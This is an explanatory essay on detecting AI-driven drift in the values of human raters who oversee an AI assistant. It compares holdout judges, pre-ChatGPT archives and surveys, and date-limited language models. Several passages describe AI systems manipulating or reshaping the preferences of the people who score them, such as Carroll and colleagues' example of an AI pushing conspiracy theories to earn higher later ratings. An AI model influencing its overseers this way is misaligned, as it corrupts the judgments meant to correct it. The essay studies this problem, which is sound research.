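| Randomized amount | How much AI each judge uses | The effect of more AI compared with less, within the range tested |
| Encouragement | Who receives a nudge | The effect of AI use on people who respond to the nudge |
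| Two-stage randomization | Each team's saturation, then who is exposed | The effect of a judge's own exposure, and of having more exposed teammates |
| Staggered introduction | When each judge starts | The effect of starting earlier, while others are still waiting |

None of these designs would detect the 2 points that AI has already added to the scores of the company's judges through news, conversation and changed institutions. That influence raises scores equally for encouraged and unencouraged raters, and for high-saturation and low-saturation teams, so subtracting one group's scores from the other's removes it, however many judges take part.

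Extending the line from the randomized-amount design below zero hours of critiques would not solve this, because the line describes only the effect of critiques, not of news or conversation. Estimating where the judges would be without AI requires judgments that AI never had a chance to influence.

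## Old texts and date-limited models as fixed reference points

A frozen reference is a record or model fixed at a date before AI was widespread, such as a text archive, a set of survey answers, or a language model trained only on text from before a cutoff date. Today's chatbots cannot have influenced what people wrote or told pollsters in 2021. A survey from that year will still contain the same answers in 2040, while a holdout judge may read an AI-written article tomorrow.

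A company studying the influence of chatbots would want a cutoff no later than November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. By then algorithms had been choosing what people saw on Twitter and elsewhere for years, so even a reference from 2021 has some AI influence.

### Archives from before ChatGPT

The programmer John Graham-Cumming keeps an online catalogue of material from before AI-generated content spread. He named it after low-background steel, which dates from before the first nuclear explosions in 1945. Later steel can contain traces of fallout, so builders of sensitive radiation detectors look for older metal.

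Robyn Speer's *wordfreq* is a database of how often people use words in more than 40 languages. Its data ends around 2021, and Speer no longer updates it. In *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, she explains that the web is now full of machine-written text, and she doubts anyone has reliable information about how people have used language since 2021. Her example is "delve", whose overall frequency rose about tenfold because of ChatGPT. She also mentions that Twitter and Reddit no longer offer their data freely, and that she doesn't want her work to help generative AI.

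The date on an archive is only the latest date its text could have been written. Speer's snapshot runs to about 2021, but its book data comes from a 2012 collection and part of its news data from 2014. A company that used it to represent the language of 2021 would partly be measuring language from a decade earlier.

Word counts could show that the dementia assistant's raters now write more like a chatbot, but not whether they have come to approve of comforting lies. To find out what people thought earlier, the company would have to search old nursing textbooks or carers' forums. These would show which arguments people made, but seldom how many people accepted them. If forty people defended comforting lies on a forum in 2019, they may have been more eager to argue about the subject than most carers were.

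### Surveys from before ChatGPT

A survey can include people who would never write a textbook or post on a forum. The World Values Survey has asked people in dozens of countries many of the same questions since 1981. Respondents rate, for instance, how justifiable divorce or euthanasia is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Most interviews for the seventh round took place between 2017 and 2022. Because everyone answers on the same scale, researchers can measure how much people disagree as well as what they think on average.

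A series of surveys is more useful than a single old one because it shows which way opinion was already moving. If acceptance of comforting lies had risen by 1 point a year from 2010 to 2021, another 5 points by 2026 would be no reason to suspect AI. The same rise after a flat decade would mean that something new had happened. Researchers could also check whether opinion moved further in countries that took up chatbots quickly, although those countries differ in wealth, age and politics too.

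Most surveys of this kind sample different people each time, so they can show that a population changed but not which members did. They are also limited to the questions someone thought to ask. No well-known series includes one about lying to a widow with dementia, and the company can't go back to 2021 to add it. Old ratings of chatbot answers would be a poor substitute, because the people who gave them had been reading AI text at work.

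### Training a model without later text

A language model trained only on old texts can respond to questions that nobody asked when those texts were written. Developers build a language model by having it predict the next piece of text across billions of words and adjusting it whenever it predicts badly. If all of those words date from before 1931, the model has nothing later to draw on.

Asking a modern model to pretend that it is 1930 works badly, though it would be far cheaper than building a date-limited model. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites a study by Li and colleagues in which telling a model to ignore what it knew still left a 52% gap between its behaviour and true ignorance. It also cites a finding that models recall economic figures even when researchers tell them to respect a historical boundary. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found in *Can Language Models Represent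 the Past without Anachronism?* that showing a modern model examples of old prose did not make it write in a convincing period style. Training it further on old prose produced text that fooled an automated judge, but human readers could still tell it from genuine period prose.

The alternative is to train a model from scratch. Researchers collect dated documents, convert page scans into text, remove later additions, and train the model on the rest. At this stage the model can only continue a passage, so they usually train it further on example questions and answers. They can then ask it a question many times and count how often it gives each answer, or measure which of two answers it assigns a higher probability.

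Several teams have recently built date-limited models. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions up to the end of 1930. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which was trained almost entirely on books in Harvard Library's collections. Researchers at the University of Zurich made versions of Ranke-4B with five different cutoffs, according to daily.dev, a news site for programmers. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes three small Polish models built for about $104.

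| Model | Training text | Amount of text (tokens) | Size of largest version (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | English to 1930 | 260 billion | 13 billion |
| TypewriterLM | English, 1700–1913 | 54 billion | 7.24 billion |
| Ranke-4B | Cutoffs in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946 | 80 billion | 4 billion |
| Wieszcz-XIX | Polish, 1800–1918 | 6.7 billion | 0.35 billion |

(Tokens are the words and parts of words that a model reads, and parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it.)

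All these cutoffs are far too early for a company that wants to know what chatbots have changed. Luo and colleagues mention other families of models with a new cutoff every year from 2000 to 2024, the largest with 4 billion parameters. Researchers have used these mainly in finance, to make sure that a model "predicting" share prices hasn't already read what happened to them. A version whose training text stops in 2021 would suit the company much better than talkie. Comparing it with the 2024 version would show whether written opinion had changed between those years, but chatbots wrote some of the text from the last two years, so the difference might not reflect any change in people.

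### Models as stand-ins for people of the past

*Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools* (Varnum, Baumard and colleagues, 2024) suggested using such models in behavioural science. As Popular Science explains in *This AI thinks it's the 1800s*, psychologists could give questionnaires to a model trained on the writing of people who are no longer alive to answer them.

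Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, apply a similar idea to AI safety. They worry that AI systems will reinforce the moral views of their time and so prevent people from correcting those views. They gathered 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and made two models for each of nine centuries, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. To compare the models' values, they used about 5,100 questions, drawn from moral dilemmas and psychological questionnaires, and reduced each model's answers to a profile of 19 numbers.

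Qiu and colleagues then set three tasks for methods that train AI on human values. In PG-Follow, the AI has to keep up with the values of a human stand-in as they change from century to century. In PG-Predict, it scores better by approaching the values of later centuries early. In PG-Coevolve, the AI learns from the stand-in's preferences, and the stand-in is trained further on the AI's output. The researchers compare the stand-in's values with the course history took.

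PG-Coevolve is close to a simulated holdout experiment. The stand-in that reads AI output resembles the exposed judge, and the historical models show how values changed with almost no AI. However, it gives higher scores for resembling later centuries, which builds in the assumption that values improved over time. A company measuring drift would need to drop that assumption and record only how far exposed and unexposed values had diverged.

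A more serious weakness is that Qiu and colleagues started with Llama 3, a Meta model already trained on modern web text, and trained it further on each century's writing. Their model of the 1700s may therefore give an answer learned from the internet, just as a modern model told to answer as if it were 1930 would.

### How later text gets in

The training data for models trained from scratch can also contain later text. A library may give the wrong year for a book, or an old novel may have a modern introduction. Levine and colleagues found that the most accurate modern systems for converting scans into text inserted modern facts into old pages.

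One way to look for leaks is to measure how much a text surprises the model:

Surprise = −log₂(probability the model gives the text) / length of the text in bytes

A byte is roughly one letter, and each extra bit of surprise per byte means the model assigned each letter half the probability on average. If the cutoff worked, surprise should be higher for later events than for earlier ones. Luo and colleagues tested this with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Models trained on old text showed more surprise at events after their cutoffs, while a modern model's surprise stayed roughly level throughout. Levine and colleagues ran a similar test on talkie with nearly 5,000 event descriptions from the *New York Times*. Surprise rose after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

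Kocur tested vocabulary instead. His largest model needed about 3.1 more bits per byte to encode words from after 1918 than words from the period, which means it treated each letter of the later words as between eight and nine times less likely. Modern Polish models showed no such difference.

These averages can hide individual leaks. An earlier version of talkie, whose training data was supposed to end in 1930, was asked who was president of the United States in 1936. It named Franklin Roosevelt and listed laws he had signed. The newer version can give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Levine and colleagues had used software to filter out documents with suspicious phrases, but it missed some.

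Kocur's search for leaks shows why filtering is difficult. He looked for words such as "gestapo" and for years after 1918, but he couldn't delete every document with a suspicious word or date because some were genuine. "Stalin" was a surname in the press in 1914, a scanning error had turned 1289 into 1989, and a loan from 1908 ran until 1968. After filtering, between 0.04% and 0.38% of the training text was still probably or possibly from after 1918. The upper figure is nearly 90 megabytes, or roughly a hundred long novels.

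The remaining text included a Polish translation of Proust from the late 1930s. It mentions no later events, so a test that looks for them would miss it, but its wording still reflects the assumptions of the translator's decade. Leaked moral opinions could be just as hard to detect. If AI-written text leaked into a 2021 model, that would be worse for the company, because it would shift the baseline towards the influence the company wants to measure.

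### How chat training brings modern opinions back

The second round of training, which teaches a model to answer questions, creates a different problem because the usual examples come from modern people or AI systems and reflect their idea of a good answer. Levine and colleagues avoided these at first by taking examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and letter-writing guides. But then they had talkie answer many requests and used Claude to judge which answers followed instructions best. Claude's average rating of talkie's answers rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5.

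Levine and colleagues concede that this inevitably makes talkie behave in ways that don't belong to 1930. After the same kind of training, an earlier version wrote its answers as lists, like modern web articles. A slightly more modern attitude to obedience or divorce would be harder to spot than a list. An AI system also decided which of the model's answers were good, which is awkward for anyone who wants a reference free of AI influence.

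Luo and colleagues took more care with TypewriterLM. Each answer in its training examples could use only words from one particular old document, plus common words such as "the" and "this". But Claude wrote the questions for the first thousand examples, and modern AI systems also helped choose which examples to keep. A modern AI judge biased toward gentle answers could select them from old books without adding any modern words.

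Models with more recent cutoffs have the same difficulty. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) used a modern model to filter existing chat examples, keeping only "timeless" ones that mention no real people, events, dates or trends. This removes facts that could reveal the year, but an example of how to comfort a grieving friend could pass the filter and still teach a moral opinion that few people would have shared at the cutoff date.

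The company could avoid the influence of chat training by skipping the second round of training. It could give the original model the start of a sentence, such as "To tell the widow that her husband was at the shops would be", and compare the probabilities the model assigns to "kind" and "wrong" as the next word. The result may depend heavily on how the company words the sentence.

### Whose opinion the model gives

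Books overrepresent people who had the education, time and money to write them. Ward nurses in 1913 probably told comforting lies often, but the clergymen who condemned lying were more likely to publish. Varnum told Scientific American that researchers might adjust the models or weight their answers to allow for this bias, and check the results against other historical records. He expects this to be difficult.

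Modern models have a similar bias even though far more people write today. *Which Humans?* compared models' answers with psychological data from many countries and found that they were most similar to the answers of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. The similarity decreased as populations differed more from that description.

A cutoff date also marks only the end of the period a model's texts cover. As Digital Humanities Now points out in *Editors' Choice* (2026), talkie learned from texts up to 1930, not only from texts of 1930. Most of TypewriterLM's text dates from the 1800s, so its answers may be closer to Victorian opinion than to that of 1913. Similarly, if much of a 2021 model's text came from 2010, the company could mistake a change that took place between 2010 and 2021 for a more recent one.

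Even if the model were trained on a perfect sample of writing, its answer would not be a person's judgment. The historian's newsletter Res Obscura, in *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, describes such a model as a "simulated collectivity". Asking it the same question 1,000 times is not the same as surveying 1,000 people. The answers would vary only because the software picks its words partly at random, and the variation needn't match how much people disagreed. The company therefore couldn't use the usual formulas for the margin of error.

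Nobody can check talkie's answers against people from 1930, either. A 2021 model is easier to check, because the company can ask it questions from 2021 surveys and see whether it reproduces the results. Close agreement would justify some confidence in its answers to similar questions. *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds* noted in 2024 that little evidence directly compared even modern models with samples of real people.

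The models may also misunderstand the question. On an easy set of school science questions, most with four options, TypewriterLM got 43% right and talkie's base version 56%, compared with 77% for a smaller modern model. Some of that difference comes from topics nobody knew about when the models' training texts were written, but a model this weak may also fail to follow a long story about a patient, her daughter and her nurse.

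### Asking the past about an AI companion

Suppose a widow has talked every evening for two years to an AI companion that remembers everything she has told it. Her care home wants to cancel the subscription, which would erase the companion. The company asks its raters whether this would wrong only the widow or also the companion.

An archive from 2021 contains novels and philosophy papers about robots, but the relationships with machines in them are mostly imagined. If a survey that year had asked whether a machine might deserve moral consideration, most respondents would probably have thought of a robot from a film, and few would have had two years of conversations with an AI to think about.

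Someone would first need to tell a model from 1930 what the companion is. The company could describe it as a machine that composes letters, which would sound like an elaborate typewriter that nobody can wrong, or as a mind without a body, which would sound like a ghost. The description would largely decide the model's answer, and people who live with AI would have written it. The model would also fill gaps with what its texts contain. The Decoder reports in *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* that talkie described steamships, railways and penny novels when someone asked it to imagine 2026.

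Part of the question is much older than AI, though. People have long argued about whether an institution may take away something a lonely person loves, and how much her attachment should count when others think it foolish. An old survey or model might offer a usable baseline for what the home owes the widow, but it offers very little on what anyone owes the companion.

### Fixing values just before superhuman AI

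Roger Dearnaley doubts that anyone could work out what people would value in a world without AI. He thinks a superhuman AI could more easily aim at what people valued just before such AI appeared, perhaps in the late 2020s, because it could interpret the entire internet they left behind, including videos and other records.

Dearnaley objects to this option because people in the 2020s will have naive views about technology they have never used, such as genetic engineering, merging bodies with machines, and uploading (copying a person's mind into a computer). Someone who has never met an uploaded person may have an opinion about whether deleting one is murder, but he doesn't think later generations should follow it. The problem gets worse with time, because each new technology raises questions that people in the 2020s never considered. He also considers averaging people's values over a long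 period, but this would only slow an AI that was gradually changing those values.

The late 2020s would be too late, because hundreds of millions of people will have used chatbots for years by then and the fixed values would already include some of the influence the company wants to measure. A date before late 2022 avoids this but makes the views on AI even more naive.

The company's position is easier than that of Dearnaley's AI in one respect, because the company doesn't have to obey its reference. Kocur warns that his models reproduce antisemitic statements from their sources, and Levine and colleagues warn that talkie can be offensive. Such a model shouldn't decide how to treat patients, but the company could still use one to show that opinion had changed since the model's texts appeared. Whether the older opinion deserves any deference is a separate question.

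### Adding an old survey to a living group

A frozen reference can detect something that the gap between exposed and unexposed judges cannot. Suppose that a survey in 2021 did ask about the comforting lie, and people similar to the company's raters gave it an average of 46 out of 100. In the invented results below, both groups of judges end up with the same score, so the gap is zero in every row:

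| What happened after 2021 | 2021 survey | Unexposed judges now | Exposed judges now | Gap | Change since 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46 | 46 | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| AI moved everyone | 46 | 58 | 58 | 0 | 12 |
| A medical study moved everyone | 46 | 58 | 58 | 0 | 12 |

The old survey shows that opinion has moved by 12 points, a change the company might have missed with only its judges' scores from this year. If the survey had been repeated every year, the company could also see when the movement began. But the survey gives the same result whether AI or the medical study caused the change. Even a start date of 2023 would not identify the cause, because the study might have come out that year.

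Living judges are better at separating those causes, as long as AI hasn't yet reached everyone. In the company's own study, the unexposed judges finished at 53, which is 7 points above the old survey's 2021 figure. But neither the survey nor the judges could show how much of that difference was spillover.

The company can collect this extra evidence with little effort by copying some questions word for word from surveys that predate ChatGPT into its January and October tests. It should choose surveys whose respondents resemble its raters, or give more weight to the respondents who do. Otherwise, a difference between raters and the general public could look like a change over time.

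## Whether unexposed people can judge AI-era tasks

Unlike an old survey, an unexposed judge can answer questions about recent inventions, but she may not understand the inventions. Suppose the care home can afford either the widow's AI companion or monthly outings for all its residents. The company asks its judges to rate, from 0 to 100, how acceptable it would be to give up the outings and keep the companion. A judge who has never had a long conversation with a chatbot may picture something like a talking clock and base her score on that.

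This leads to a general argument against holdout groups:

1. To compare two groups, a company needs both of them to judge the same cases.
2. People can understand many AI-era cases only if they have experience with AI.
3. Experience with AI is exposure.
4. So keeping judges unexposed makes them less able to judge many of the cases the company cares about.

If this is right, the company has to choose between judges who are independent of AI and judges who understand it.

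### Giving both groups the same cases

The company can't calculate a gap between the groups if one rates the companion and the other rates the comforting lie. But the groups only need to take the same test, which could consist of fifty cases that people without AI experience can understand.

If the test includes a case that only one group understands, random assignment can't show whether a gap in ratings comes from changed values or better understanding. Suppose both groups rate keeping an AI companion at 30 in January, and by October the exposed judges rate it at 52 and the unexposed judges at 34. The 18-point gap is a real effect of AI exposure on the ratings. But some exposed judges may have learned what a companion can do, and would have rated it at 52 in January if they had known.

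The company could add a short quiz that asks, for example, whether the companion remembers last week's conversations. If many judges answer incorrectly, the company should drop the case for everyone. Dropping only the judges who fail would undo the random assignment, because the remaining unexposed judges would be unusually well informed.

### Hitchens and the waterboard

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a similar problem when Wei Dai suggested that AI could learn from idealized people in safe surroundings. Shah said he would often trust real people in a situation more than idealized people reasoning about it from a distance. His example was the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who considered waterboarding an acceptable way to interrogate prisoners but quickly changed his mind when he voluntarily underwent it. Hitchens must already have known that it was very unpleasant, since it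 would otherwise be useless for interrogation, so it is hard to say what he learned.

Paul Christiano replied that idealized people could also choose to have such experiences if they thought doing so would improve their views. Dai added that, unlike real people, they would not have to face anything strange before they were ready. Shah withdrew his objection, explaining that he had thought the purpose was to shield people from experiences that might corrupt them. He still saw a smaller problem in that an idealized person might choose not to be waterboarded even though the experience matters for deciding what should happen to somebody else.

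Christiano's reply helps a holdout group much less. We imagine idealized people to find out what they would conclude under good conditions, so any experience that improves their views is welcome. A holdout group is useful because its members haven't been exposed to AI. If a judge in the group chooses to spend a month with an AI companion, she may judge companions better afterwards, but her answers no longer show what she would have thought without AI.

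An AI could also predict what the same imaginary person would conclude with and without the month, and compare the two conclusions. A real judge can't undo the month if it misleads her. She is also limited to the companions on sale, while Christiano's idealized people can have whatever experiences they think would be most useful.

Hitchens is only one person, and pain may be unusually hard to convey in words. Jurors decide cases about operations they have never had, and nobody expects them to have the operation first. Hitchens's story shows that experience can change a moral judgment, but not how often people need experience to judge AI-era cases.

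### What inexperienced people miss

Experience with AI appears to help people with a simpler task, recognising AI-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, paid nine people to label 60 articles as human-written or AI-written. GPT-4o had written half of them. The four people who rarely or never wrote with AI labelled 57% of the AI articles as AI-written, but also just over half of the human ones, so they did little better than guessing. They still rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. The five who often used AI for writing correctly identified 93% of the AI articles and mislabelled about 4% of the human ones.

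The inexperienced readers took any fancy word as a sign of AI, while the experienced ones knew which words chatbots overuse. The researchers recruited four of the five experienced readers for their resemblance to an early top scorer, so the true difference between heavy users and other people may be smaller than the study found.

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, found no significant link between how often 254 Czech speakers used AI and how well they could tell its writing from a person's. They asked about AI use of any kind, and their passages were only about 100 words long. Both results could be right, because someone who edits AI prose every day probably learns more about its style than someone who asks a chatbot for recipes.

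A rater already knows that an AI wrote the answers, so she doesn't need to be able to detect AI writing. But if she doesn't recognise a chatbot's stock phrases, she may mistake one for real warmth towards the widow and score the answer higher.

For many tasks, knowledge of the subject matters more than knowledge of AI. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that non-specialists can't reliably tell whether an AI's health advice is clinically appropriate. *Confirmation bias* tested 106 non-experts on questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, they saw which of two answers GPT-4 chose, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without AI. They were right about 74% of the time, and would have been right 75% of the time by always agreeing with GPT-4.

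Researching the questions made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones, though the increase was smaller for wrong answers. One participant, who didn't understand a legal question even after researching it, leaned towards the AI's answer because the AI was usually right. The experiment had no group that researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers, so it can't show whether unexposed judges would have done better. GPT-4 is also an old model now, and people may find newer models' mistakes harder to spot.

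The company can recruit experienced dementia nurses for both groups, so that the unexposed judges know the subject. This would help, but experts miss errors too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught only 44% of the errors researchers planted and objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

### How much exposure it takes to learn

Experience with AI counts as exposure, but people may need very little of it. Milička and colleagues showed each participant 17 pairs of passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and asked them to tell which was which. A random half of the participants learned after each pair whether they were correct. The group that got this feedback was right 65.1% of the time and improved as they went along. The others were right 55.4% of the time, didn't improve, and made the most mistakes when they felt most certain.

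Both groups read roughly 1,700 words of AI text, but the group that got feedback learned something useful in that session and the other learned almost nothing, so the feedback made the difference. A company can't give this kind of feedback on moral questions, which have no answer key. It could give feedback on facts about the companion, such as what it remembers and when it makes things up.

Most holdout judges will also have used chatbots before the study, so they will still know what a chatbot is after ten months without one. They would mainly fall behind on products that came out after January. A holdout group that lasted five years would miss much more, so the argument about competence is most serious for the long studies that could detect slow drift.

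### Exposed judges gain and lose skills too

The company shouldn't assume that its exposed judges stay equally competent all year while the unexposed ones fall behind. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), online workers checked the facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini. They were right 75.1% of the time without AI help, while an AI checker was right 87.7% of the time. In a later round, workers from the same pool, who had more practice by then, were right 82.7% of the time without help.

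Practice at checking facts probably explains most of the improvement, but everyone practised on AI-written sentences, so the study can't separate the effect of practice from the effect of exposure to AI writing. The company could let its unexposed judges practise on answers written by people. Otherwise the exposed judges might become better raters only because they rate more.

Using AI can also weaken people's skills. Doctors who perform colonoscopies look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and some use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In colonoscopies without AI, these doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% in the three months after. The 95% confidence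 interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The study had no comparison group, so something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, and that the extra work might explain the drop.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss. They followed 13 doctors in Norway who worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

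| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's result after AI differed significantly from its result before. But three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period, so the study could have missed a modest change.

Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain why the two studies disagree. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some colonoscopies but not others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The loss of skill may therefore disappear once people stop using AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) even provides some evidence of a lasting benefit. It reports better later results from doctors who had trained with AI, though it studied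 only six.

The company's monthly AI-free sessions resemble the Polish study, because the exposed judges go back to their critiques the next day. A test several weeks after the critiques stop would be more like the Norwegian study. If exposed judges miss more factual mistakes than unexposed judges in the monthly sessions but not in the later test, their loss of skill was probably temporary. Finding polyps is not a moral judgment, but missing a fact can affect one. If a rater overlooks that the widow has already asked twice for the truth, the rater may accept a comforting lie they would otherwise have rejected.

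### Cases that do and don't translate

An unexposed judge's lack of experience matters more in some cases than in others. She needs no knowledge of AI to judge the comforting lie, because nurses told such lies long before chatbots existed.

Some new cases can be restated as familiar ones. Suppose the assistant phones the widow every evening in her dead husband's voice. The company could instead ask unexposed people about a neighbour who makes the same calls by imitating the husband. To check that the two cases are equivalent, it could ask exposed judges about both. If they gave the neighbour 30 and the assistant 45, the restated case would have left out something that matters to them, perhaps that the neighbour knows he is deceiving her.

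Other cases presuppose experience with AI, such as the choice between the companion and the outings. Many judges might keep the companion if the company compared it to a paid visitor, but few would if the company compared it to a television. The judgment depends mostly on which comparison is right, and people who have used a companion will decide that partly from their experience with it.

But using AI doesn't prepare people for every new case. In the discussion of idealized people, one participant trusted gut feelings more than elaborate moral theories. Dai replied that gut feelings come from a narrow range of situations, and imagined a computer game that had accidentally evolved creatures that seemed sentient. Nobody has experience that would help them judge whether switching the game off would be wrong. Dai pointed out that keeping it running isn't a safe choice either, because it could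 waste resources that would do more good elsewhere.

### What a test of familiar cases would miss

The company could test its judges only on familiar cases and on new ones that translate well. The invented results below show what it might miss:

| Case | Change in exposed judges | Change in unexposed judges | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The comforting lie | +8 | +3 | 5 |
| The husband's voice, retold with a neighbour | +7 | +3 | 4 |
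| The companion or the outings | +22 | +4 | 18 |

The average gap is 4.5 points across the first two cases and 9 across all three, so the company would report half the effect if it left out the companion. Including it would produce a figure the company can't fully interpret, because some of the companion's 18-point gap may come from better understanding.

Nobody has measured whether value drift is larger in cases like the AI companion, but there are reasons to expect it. Most people have argued about lying since childhood and have a settled opinion, while few have thought much about what an AI companion is worth. In Hall and colleagues' park experiment, people with weaker opinions were less likely to notice that their answers had been reversed. A person may also form her first opinion about AI companions while talking to one.

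In these cases, the company may do better with a study that varies the amount of exposure. If all its judges have used a companion and a random half also read critiques of companions, everyone understands the question. However, the study could not detect any effect of the companion itself.

### Briefings by people

To keep its judges unexposed, the company could have a person write two pages on what the companion does, including accounts from people who have used one, and give the pages to both groups. This would correct simple mistakes like the talking clock, but it might not do much more. Milička and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on recognising AI text in which only training with examples significantly improved people's results, while written instructions did not. Examples of AI text would expose the judges, and Hitchens's case suggests that even a good description can leave something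 out.

The wording of the briefing could also influence the answers. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that people attribute different mental capacities to language models when the models are presented as companions. The company could write two briefings, one about a "companion" and one about a "conversation program", and assign them at random within each group. If the scores depended heavily on which briefing people read, they would reflect the company's wording as much as the judges' values.

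Anyone who knows AI companions well enough to describe them has been exposed to AI, so a briefing they write would carry some indirect AI influence. Giving both groups the same briefing makes it less likely to create a difference between them. Briefings can also help show whether the groups differ in knowledge or in values.

### A supervised session before leaving the group

Another option is to expose each unexposed judge briefly at the end of her service. She takes the October test, spends an afternoon with a companion under supervision, rates the cases about companions, and then leaves the holdout group permanently. The exposed judges have the same kind of session. The unexposed judges may not have understood these cases in January, so the company would ignore the January scores and compare the two groups' scores after the session. Random assignment makes this comparison fair, though it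 usually requires more judges than one that uses the January scores.

The session should avoid the questions on the test. A judge could talk to the companion about gardening, for example, and learn how it remembers and replies without hearing it defend comforting lies. Teng and colleagues found that five minutes of one-sided argument could shift moral ratings, so even a short session could do harm if badly designed. But a judge can't learn in one afternoon what it is like to rely on a companion for two years.

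Each judge can do this only once. If the company has 200 unexposed judges and retires 40 of them each year, it can compare only those 40 with its 200 exposed judges on the companion cases. With a standard deviation of 15 points, it could reliably detect only gaps of about 7 points or more, compared with about 4 if all 200 took part. The company would do better to save the session for the end of the study, when it no longer needs to keep anyone unexposed.

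### Fresh recruits

The company could also replace retired judges with new ones. They would have no old answers to remember, but the company would have no earlier scores with which to measure how they had changed. New judges would also have less practice, and the workers in Jain and colleagues' study became 7.6 percentage points more accurate between rounds. If the company compared unexposed beginners with exposed veterans, it could mistake a lack of practice for an effect of AI.

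A holdout study should compare beginners with beginners by randomly assigning each year's new raters to work with or without critiques. Later recruits will probably need less explanation of what an AI companion is, but they will also have lived with AI for longer.

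## Whether a difference shows corruption or learning

Suppose the company with the dementia assistant has ruled out chance, dropouts and misunderstood questions, and the AI critiques did cause its 5-point gap. It still doesn't know whether the exposed judges' 58 or the unexposed judges' 53 is closer to the right answer. The critiques may have taught the exposed judges something true about grief and memory, or just worn them down, and the unexposed judges could be wrong for other reasons.

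### Abolitionism as drift

In a hypothetical holdout study on slavery, a researcher in 1785 moves 200 randomly chosen English people to a remote island without newspapers or letters, and leaves another 200 at home. Two years later, campaigners in London form a society to abolish the slave trade. They publish testimony about conditions on slave ships, and in 1789 Olaudah Equiano publishes an account of his enslavement. In 1792 hundreds of thousands of people sign petitions against the trade.

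If the researcher surveyed both groups that year, the people at home would probably condemn the trade far more strongly than the islanders. The islanders would have kept their old opinion largely because nobody had told them what happened on the ships. The researcher could correctly report that abolitionist argument had caused value drift, but if he treated the islanders as the standard, he would wrongly conclude that the campaign had corrupted the country.

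In a study that began in 1840, the isolated group could have ended up closer to the truth. Theories that ranked human races by supposed biological worth spread through Europe in the following decades, and a group on an island would have missed them. The researcher would have done the same subtraction and might have found a gap of the same size.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe the same difficulty mathematically. They define influence much as a holdout study does. An AI influences a person's preferences if they develop differently from how they would have developed without it. In one of their examples, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob scores this at −100 before he becomes a believer and at +100 afterwards. If the AI does it three times, the total depends on which Bob does the scoring:

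| Who scores | First time | Second time | Third time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 |
| Bob as he is each time | −100 | +100 | +100 | +100 |
| Bob as he ends up | +100 | +100 | +100 | +300 |

Most people would side with the original Bob. But Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence look desirable. If the AI had instead coaxed Bob into exercises that he hated at first and later valued, many people would side with the later Bob, and we can't tell from the numbers which story is right.

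### Legitimate and illegitimate change

*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a paper for a 2023 workshop on AI and moral philosophy, argues that human values are malleable and can change in legitimate or illegitimate ways. AI systems are increasingly able to affect these changes. The paper concludes that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate change nor prevent legitimate change. A company that always restored its raters' old values would undo illegitimate changes, but it would also prevent legitimate ones.

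Legitimacy here concerns how a change came about. Someone can dislike another person's new values and see nothing wrong with how she acquired them, just as someone can think a government is terrible and still accept that it won a fair election. Corruption in overseers is close to illegitimate change in this sense.

One researcher illustrates the difference between corruption and learning with three people who come to love jazz. The first suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening and going to concerts until he enjoys it. The second joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. The third watches whatever a video site recommends and becomes obsessed within a few weeks. The researcher proposes judging each change by how far the person directed it and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. The first case passes this test,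 the second fails, and the third falls somewhere in between.

The dementia rater is probably closest to the person on the video site. She didn't go looking for a new view of comforting lies, and her job requires her to read the critiques. But nobody is drugging her, and she can disagree with any of them.

### How the change came about

Before the company can examine the critiques for manipulation, it has to decide what counts as manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing people to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and contrasts it with rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. It adds that researchers disagree about how to tell the two apart in practice.

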